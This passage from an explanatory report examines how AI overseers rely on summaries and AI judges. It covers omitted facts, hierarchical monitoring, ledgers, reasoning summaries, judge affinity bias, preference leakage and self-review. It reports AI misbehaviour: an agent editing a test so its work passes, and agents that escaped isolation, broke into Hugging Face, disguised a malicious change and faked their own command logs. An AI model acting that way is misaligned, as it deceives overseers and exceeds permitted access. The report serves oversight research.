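Nobody can read an activation, but the engineer could read the whole 4,000-entry log if she had the time, so she can check any sentence in the summary against it. If she looked for the duplicate-charge repair, she would find none. The claim that all tests now pass is true, but it leaves out the edit to one test. Nothing in that claim would lead her to the log entry for the edit, so she would have to suspect the omission already or come across the entry while reading.

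Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only if the reader needed the missing fact. A summary of how long the night's work took could reasonably leave out the edited test. A summariser has to predict what its readers will want to know, and it may be wrong about that without writing anything false.

### Dropped qualifiers

Sometimes a summary keeps a claim but omits its conditions. Readers can catch this more easily than an event the summary omits entirely, because they still have a sentence to compare with the source.

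In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often summaries state broader conclusions than the original texts. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, with the scientific abstracts and medical articles being summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described whole categories of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

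One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion.

For 100 medical abstracts, summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 contained generalised conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For full articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were nearly five times the odds for summaries that experts had written for doctors.

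Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that its summary would contain a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's summaries went from exceeding the originals by 26 points on this measure to exceeding them by 67, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's excess fell from 11 to 4. An overseer therefore can't assume that asking for accuracy will make a summary more accurate.

The measure is strict enough to count a change from "did not" to "does not" in a summary of a coffee study, which would mislead few readers. The models are also old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But most of the errors made claims broader, which would be a problem in oversight. A summariser that made the same kind of error might turn "the payment tests passed on the test server" into "the payment system works".

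### Summaries of summaries

Some records are too long for a model to summarise at once. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 model to summarise whole books in stages. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could judge each stage without having read the book, by comparing a summary with the slightly longer text it was based on. But later stages use only what earlier ones kept. If the summary of chapter three omits a letter that explains the ending, the final summary may not mention it, even if every later stage is accurate.

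*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which Anthropic uses to monitor how people use Claude to operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report with a harm rating and citations to typical interactions.

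The second layer can reveal things that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button might be part of a software test, but hundreds from the same user might be advertising fraud. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically listed that harm.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful, allowing for minor faults. At that rate, a report on 300 interactions would include about six summaries with serious gaps. Those gaps hardly matter for advertising fraud, because the same pattern would appear in the other 294 summaries, but they matter more if the user asked for something dangerous only once.

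Sumers and colleagues found the second-layer reports harder to test. A reviewer read the report first, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if the report suggested a violation. The team found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure is much better at exposing false alarms than missed violations, because the reviewer did not check the interactions when a report suggested no violation.

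### When a summary works better than the full record

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge often did better with a summary than with the whole record. The study used 900 records of agents doing office work, customer service and telephone support. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, wrote a "ledger" for each record, which described in order what the agent did, to whom and with what result. The target length for a ledger was about 1,100 tokens, while a typical office record had about 28,000.

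The model wrote each ledger without being told which rules would be checked later. The same model then received one rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, with either the ledger or the full record, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Scripts determined from the logs whether the agent had broken the rule, so the correct answers did not depend on another model's judgment.

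The results are reported as AUC, the chance that a record that breaks the rule scores higher than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the email rule, the small model's AUC was 0.84 with ledgers and 0.59 with full records. A larger model reading the full records reached only 0.63. Across eight sets of rules, the small model did significantly better with ledgers on four, and there was no significant difference on the others.

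A small model probably overlooks things in a long record. When Nagarajan and colleagues had it list the relevant actions before scoring, the ledger's advantage nearly disappeared. On office rules that combined several facts, the scores were 0.78 with the ledger and 0.77 with the full record. On some tasks, such as counting orders and adding up payments, the larger model did better with full records than the small one did with ledgers.

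The test suited this kind of summary because most of the rules concerned logged actions, which the ledgers were meant to record. Ledgers failed when the evidence was in long tool outputs, when a rule concerned the content of a message, and when they didn't record who had acted. For example, a ledger might show that the agent emailed the Korean supplier, but not that the email blamed the supplier for the agent's own mistake.

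### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some companies show users only a summary of a model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), summaries from Claude models were about a fifth as long as the reasoning, and the summary for one maths problem kept only the closing remarks about formatting the answer.

Such a summary is adequate if it keeps the facts needed by a monitor, a judge that looks for misconduct in a model's reasoning or actions. Length alone doesn't make it inadequate, since the ledgers were much shorter relative to their sources. There seems to be no published test that compares what the same monitor catches from a company's reasoning summary with what it catches from the raw reasoning. Li and colleagues leave this question to future work.

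The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), in which monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models that followed a misleading hint. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its final answer did not do so in 55.4% of cases. For two of the models, the figure was above 90%, though for one of them this was partly because some outputs were cut short.

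A monitor that relied on summaries could miss anywhere from almost none of these cases to more than half, depending on how reliably the summaries kept the reasoning's acknowledgement of the hint. Raw reasoning is also incomplete, since in 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Developers can also make summaries less informative by penalising a model for what its summaries reveal.

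### Reading 70,000 messages from AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records at OpenAI for six days and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

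The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. Analysis agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model did most of the reading. They searched all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and rated each example for importance. Other analysis agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports. The reports ran to more than a thousand pages and were often hard to follow, and the investigators had to defer to them to a large extent. The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually picked out the transcript passages. The analysis agents therefore chose much of the evidence that the investigators could use to check the reports.

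Some of the mistakes the investigators caught were false statements. One analysis agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Other mistakes were omissions. A draft chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. In another case, a hacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive.

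An early search for deception also missed that some agents had faked the record of their own commands. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 transcripts with faked commands or outputs. All the fakes they saw were small tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a tie to the system under review because it powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and an internal OpenAI model powered nearly all the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't catch it lying but aren't confident they would have. Nobody repeated the analysis with an unrelated model, so we can't tell whether the tie made its summaries more charitable. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have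 avoided most of its errors, but no one could have read that much in six days.

Random sampling revealed a different gap, this time in the transcripts themselves. During their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found who wrote only three of them (OpenAI later found six). Most of the attack was therefore missing from the transcripts, so no summary of them could have included it. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

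### Four ways to check

The most direct check is to trace each claim to a passage in the source. If the payment summary had cited the log entry behind "fixed the duplicate-charge problem", the engineer could have opened it and seen the edited test. A reader can catch false statements and dropped qualifiers this way, but not events the summary never mentions. The check also depends on an accurate source, and the Hugging Face transcripts were not always accurate.

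An overseer can also have a model answer the same questions from the summary and from the source. Suppose she asks "Did the agent change any tests?" If the model answers yes from the log but can't answer from the summary, she has found an omission. The questions shouldn't come from the summary, because they would then cover only what it already mentions. Asking the agent is less reliable. When OpenAI asked models whether they had done anything "sketchy", their replies were less useful to monitors than the reasoning behind them.

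A short program can sometimes answer such a question better than a model. A list of every file the agent changed would have included the edited test. Nagarajan and colleagues tried a script that listed each action with details such as email addresses and amounts. The script scored higher than the ledgers on several sets of rules about single actions, though in some of those records it had access to commands that the ledger writer did not. On office rules that combined several facts, the script scored 0.62 and the ledger scored 0.78.

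A second summariser can help because the reader can check the original wherever the two summaries differ. It helps less if both leave out the same things. Six of the ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested made significantly broader claims than the abstracts, so two of them might well make the same overstatement. Giving the second summariser a narrower task may help more, as it did when the investigators searched the transcripts specifically for tampering. There seems to be no published measurement of how many omissions a second summariser finds in agent logs.

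Finally, the overseer can read part of the record at random. This doesn't depend on the summariser's choices, but it works badly for rare events. Suppose 3 of an agent's 1,000 steps matter and she reads 100 at random. The chance that she sees at least one of the three is

$$1 - \frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{899}{999} \times \frac{898}{998} \approx 0.27$$

The three fractions multiply to about 73%, which is the chance that all three important steps are among the 900 she doesn't read. Finding nothing wrong should therefore reassure her only a little. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three, she would have to read 631 steps. If 30 steps mattered instead of 3, reading 100 would give her a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Random reading is therefore good for finding out whether a problem is common, but finding a single edited test calls for a targeted search. She would also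 have to recognise an important step when she saw it, and to sample records whose summaries look clean as well as those that look suspicious.

### Stating what the monitor read

A monitor's verdict can be accurate about a summary but wrong about the events the summary describes. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model's reasoning should state which record they examined, such as the raw reasoning or a summary of it. That person would also name the property they claim to have established and label each link between the evidence and the conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed. If any link is only assumed, the conclusion depends on that assumption.

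The same practice would work for agent logs. Suppose the judge in the payment example had read only the summary before giving the agent 9 out of 10. The statement would list the summary as the judge's evidence and include the assumption that the summary covered every change to the tests. The engineer could then ask for a list of those changes before she approved the work.

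## Do AI judges favour systems that resemble them?

A judge that reads the whole payment log may still rate the agent too highly if the two models resemble each other. A shared developer or model family is only a rough sign of resemblance, because models from different companies can learn from much the same text. Goel and colleagues, who applied the term "affinity bias" to AI judges, therefore tested whether judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are more like their own.

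### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they are alike. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image-recognition programs with people, corrects for this. It starts with the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, which is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. It then works out how much agreement chance would produce between two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and expresses the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

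$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. On 1,000 questions, each model makes 100 mistakes, and the rise in agreement from 82% to 91% increases the number of questions both get wrong from about 10 to 55.

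Suppose one of these models judges the other by marking an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. If the two give the same wrong answer on all 55 shared mistakes, the judge marks 910 of the 1,000 answers correct. An unrelated system that is also 90% accurate would match the judge on only 810 to 820. The judge would score two equally accurate systems 9 to 10 percentage points apart, even with no built-in preference for either.

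Error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers. Two models that are always wrong get a perfect score of 1, even if their wrong answers differ. The metric also does not account for confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% is almost the same as one that gives them 51% and 49%, but error consistency treats their answers as opposite.

Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to fix both problems. It keeps the same overall formula and changes the two quantities in it:

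$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

Here $D$ is the set of multiple-choice questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, $p_1(o)$ is the probability the first model gives option $o$, and $\bar{p}_1$ is the average probability it gives the correct option. The observed part is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected part assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

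In the example above, suppose every question has four options and both models are fully confident. CAPA is 0.52 if they choose the same wrong option on all 55 shared mistakes and 0.22 if they choose different wrong options every time, while error consistency is 0.5 in both cases. Even two identical models score below 1 on CAPA if they are unsure of their answers.

### Nine judges and 39 models

Goel and colleagues tested judges on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, keeping only those that a model could answer without seeing the options. Each of 39 models answered the questions once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, relying on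 their own knowledge because they had no reference answers. A model's score from a judge was the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them. The correlation between score and CAPA, the measure of similarity, averaged 0.84 (an appendix gives 0.9), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

A fair judge could produce much of this correlation, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge more, since both answer more questions correctly. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how score and similarity are related after removing the part of each that the model's accuracy predicts. The nine partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. At equal accuracy, a model whose similarity to the judge (CAPA) was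 0.1 higher got a score roughly 4 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the judge.

Smaller judges seemed to have higher partial correlations. These were about 0.6 or more for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters (the weights in the model), and 0.45 or less for the four larger ones. The lowest, for Llama-3.3-70B, is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

### What the accuracy control leaves open

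The control uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the judges marked free-text answers, and a model can be better at one than the other. Goel and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-72B, which marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51%.

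Some of the judges' apparent favouritism towards Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models could reflect real quality that the control missed. In an appendix, a panel of five models marked the free-text answers against reference answers, and the fine-tuned models from these two families did unusually well compared with their multiple-choice results. Five of the nine judges came from the same two families. The panel doesn't settle the question, because three of its five members were also Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 models. The partial correlations for the smaller Llama judge (0.65) and the Mistral judge (0.60) are harder to explain this way.

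The experiment also doesn't show whether a judge favoured familiar answers or made the same mistakes as the model it was judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests only the second possibility, using one model's answers as the answer key for other models so that style cannot matter. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. Shared mistakes are therefore enough to bias a judge towards related models, and "affinity" may be a misleading name for much of what Goel and colleagues found.

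They also point out that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. A direct test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Learning from a similar supervisor

Similarity also matters when one model supervises another's training. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a small "weak" supervisor labels training data for a larger "strong" student, which can end up more accurate than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The students initially averaged 75.1% accuracy, and the supervisors, which had already learned the tasks, averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students averaged 82.5%.

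Students gained less on tasks where they were more like their supervisor (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflected how much more accurate the supervisor was to begin with. With that gap controlled for, the correlation was weaker (−0.35) but still significant.

The older explanation for these gains is that the supervisor's labels only bring out what the student already knows. The researchers tested this by training another copy of each student on the correct labels, to estimate how much existing knowledge training could bring out. On questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the students with weak supervisors still scored 42.2%, so they had apparently learned something from their supervisors that they could not have worked out alone. A supervisor with the same gaps in knowledge as its student has less to teach it.

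### Are stronger models more alike?

Overseers will probably rely more on AI judges as systems become too capable for people to check. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

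Those models are now old, but the trend seems to have continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The three judges chose correctly 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right only 66% of the time. For two equally accurate judges, this correlation equals error consistency, so these three models from competing companies shared slightly more of their mistakes than the pair in the worked example.

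Sharing a provider made little difference to how strongly judges' errors correlated. The correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier judges (the most capable ones) from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one. Adjusting for how hard the small judges found each pair barely changed the figures for frontier judges.

Wrong labels in the test could explain some of these shared errors, because judges that answer a mislabelled item correctly are all marked wrong on it. At 92% accuracy, each judge made only about 32 errors, so 10 wrong labels among the 400 would produce a correlation of about 0.3 even if all the other errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of random label errors, but only on the small open judges, which make many more mistakes. They don't claim to know why frontier judges err together. Training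 small judges with one common reinforcement learning method slightly reduced their shared errors, so that method alone is unlikely to be the cause.

Other tests from 2026 had mostly similar results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found more variation. It measured how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks, and the Claude and Gemini models were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.12), while most of the others were very alike (0.90 on average). An overseer who wants a dissimilar judge may therefore still find one among frontier models, but would have to measure similarity on the relevant task. There seems to be no published repeat of the 39-model experiment with 2026 models, so nobody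 knows whether these more similar mistakes have also made judges' scores more biased.

### Judges and their own families

It is easier to tell whether a judge and the system it evaluates belong to the same model family than whether they make the same mistakes, because model names are public. It is harder to measure how belonging to the same family affects the judge's decisions, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen answers because they are better.

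*Who Judges Matters* had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) make a total of 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. To measure bias, the study compared the support each family's answers got from their own judge with the support the same answers got from the other judges. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a gain of 7.6 percentage points for both families. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4. Subtracting a judge's support for other families from its support for its own would be misleading. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge look unbiased, because Qwen's answers did well with every judge and Yi's did badly.

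Two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which also had results from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, accounting for the two people's verdicts did not reduce the family effect. Judges gave words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave words in other answers, and adjusting for this difference in predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar text, but it doesn't prove it, since an answer might be predictable to a judge because it has qualities that deserve credit.

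The results for newer judges are mixed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare pairs of responses from 4,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems more than the human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's systems less than the voters did. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. The three Anthropic judges differed even in the direction of their bias, so a judge's developer is a poor guide to its bias. The human votes are an imperfect standard because each conversation had only one vote, from a user who may have chosen the worse response.

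*GAUGE* (2026), a test of customer-facing agents, compared ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a seven-point scale. Claude rated agents higher than GPT did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. This could mean that the Claude judge overrated Claude agents, that the GPT judge underrated them, or both. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so the choice of judge would matter less to someone picking the best agent than to an overseer who approves any agent above a fixed score.

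How lenient a judge is overall can also hide or imitate a preference for its own family. In *Re-Search* (2026), three open models judged a group of systems that included themselves. GPT-OSS-120B scored its own family 0.13 points below the average of the other judges, but it scored all other systems 0.46 points below that average, giving its family a relative advantage of 0.33 points. Gemma-4-31B scored every system about 1.2 points higher than the other judges did, a much larger effect than any family preference in the study.

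Some tests found no favouritism. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether agents recognise when they should not act. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as judge, 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% with GLM-5, an open model from another developer. GPT-5.4 also agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 97.1% of the responses they checked. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges and found no consistent advantage for either family. One possible reason is that judging whether an agent acted when it shouldn't have leaves less room for taste than choosing between two chatty responses. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

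### Preference leakage

A judge can also have a tie to a system from another family if the judge helped to train that system. In distillation, a student model learns its teacher's style along with its knowledge. If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may favour the style that the student learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind the buffer-overflow case) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They define it as a judge giving a higher score than an equally skilled but unrelated judge would, because it is related to the model that generated the training data.

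The generator and the judge can be related in three ways. They may be the same model. One may be a fine-tuned version of the other or have been trained on its outputs. Or both may belong to one family, with similar designs and overlapping training data.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions with only pre-training, because the fine-tuned versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. The three generators then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions. For students $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

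$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when student $j$'s teacher is the judge, and $A_{ij}$ is student $i$'s average over the two judges. With Mistral students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, this would mean that each student won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

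The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with Qwen students were similar. The score compares the judges only with each other, so two judges with the same bias would score zero, however strong that bias was. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that the judges were fair. All the large scores involve Gemini, but the score can't show which judge in a pair caused the disagreement.

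The effect was smaller for more distant ties. These figures are averages over both sets of questions for Mistral students in the GPT and Gemini comparison:

| Tie between the data generator and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
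| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance tests, the student learned from another Mistral model, which had learned from the judge. The student was never trained on the judge's writing, but almost all of the effect remained.

When Li and colleagues mixed the generated training answers with text from people or other models, the score fell in proportion, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared. When the generator only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them, the score fell to 5.2%. Leakage was lowest for mathematics questions and higher for writing and programming questions.

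The judges recognised their own students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy, around the level of chance. A small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three teachers an answer came from 82.4% of the time. The habits were therefore present in the text, and the judges seem to have rewarded them without identifying the source. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style reduced the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. It reduced the Llama and Gemini score only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

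### Why leaving the judge out of the ranking is not enough

Some public leaderboards that use a language model as the judge leave that model out of the ranking so that it can't judge its own answers, but they still rank its "students" (models trained on its output) and other related models. AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the two question sets in the leakage experiments, is also a public leaderboard with a GPT-4 model as its judge. Li and colleagues compared its rankings with those of LMArena, which uses human votes. AlpacaEval ranked the GPT-4 judge one position higher than LMArena did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as the judge's students, an average of 1.33 positions higher. With so few models, this is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but leaving GPT-4 out of the ranking would not have changed where the Vicuna models stood relative to the other models.

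The engineer with the payment software would have the same difficulty. She could replace the judge with a model from a different company, but the agent's developer might have used that company's model to write training examples. Developers often don't disclose this, and the final student's answers may not reveal it either. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students took on their teachers' preferences between demographic groups even when they learned only from the teachers' labels for ordinary tasks, with no opinions in the data.

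A developer can at least avoid using the same judge for training and testing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses a different judge for each, but acknowledges that they are separated only within the experiment. The two judges may still have learned from the same text in pre-training.

Correcting the scores afterwards is another option. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, each including an answer from one of GPT-4's student models. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred other models. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends using questions with known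 answers to measure such errors separately for every combination of judge and system, because a correction that works for one system may be wrong for another.

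## What happens when a model reviews its own work?

A judge is most closely tied to the system under review when both are the same model. Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone accepts them, because this is easy to set up and costs less than running a separate judge. The engineer with the payment software might ask her agent in the morning whether the work it did overnight is safe to approve.

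Two biases could affect a model's review of its own work. A model with self-preference tends to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, for example when it chooses between its own repair and another model's. A model with self-attribution bias tends to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents that action as the model's own. Researchers test for self-preference by having a model compare two pieces of work, and for self-attribution bias by comparing two ratings of the same piece.

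### Recognition and familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. This result suggested that recognition causes self-preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in the same year that the cause was familiarity, an explanation that *Who Judges Matters* later gave for family preference. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives each word a one in ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Judges tend to give higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge could favour its own writing without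 recognising it.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether self-preference is linked to self-recognition in five judge models. In separate conversations, each judge chose the better of two answers and said which one it had written. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63. This doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a judge that can't tell which answer it wrote might claim the one it agrees with.

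### Telling bias from a correct belief

A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. In Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension test, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons. Its answer was better in 66%, so most of this preference was justified.

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers use "gold judges", models from other families whose verdicts stand in for the correct answers. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarise 1,000 news articles, then had Llama pick the better summary of each article. The gold judges, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voted on the same pairs. When Llama chose its own summary, the researchers counted the preference as legitimate if most gold judges agreed and illegitimate if most chose GPT-3.5's summary. They checked 283 of the gold judges' decisions by hand, but the method still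 depends on those judges not sharing a bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. Unjustified self-preference remained mainly on questions the judging model had answered badly.

There may be a simple reason for this. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so might accept a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For each question $x$, they calculated

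$$\Delta(x) = s(x, \text{own wrong answer}) - s(x, \text{other model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same better one. Only a positive average difference counts as self-preference. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, which looks like a bias. But the average difference was −6.5 percentage points, so it was even more willing to accept wrong answers from other models. Gemma-2-9B did show a bias on open-ended questions, where its 43.5% fell to 22.9 points after the correction.

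Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, using 16 models, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. They also report in their introduction that the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but they describe this figure differently in the abstract, so the loss of significance is safer to rely on.

Even if uncertainty explains most self-preference, self-review isn't safe, because the judge still passes wrong answers when it can't tell they're wrong. Models also share many mistakes, so the other model's wrong answer may often be the same as the judge's. The correction then removes the effect of the shared mistake. That makes sense for measuring self-preference, but an overseer wants to know how many of a model's errors get past its own review, whatever the reason.

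### Some models mark themselves down

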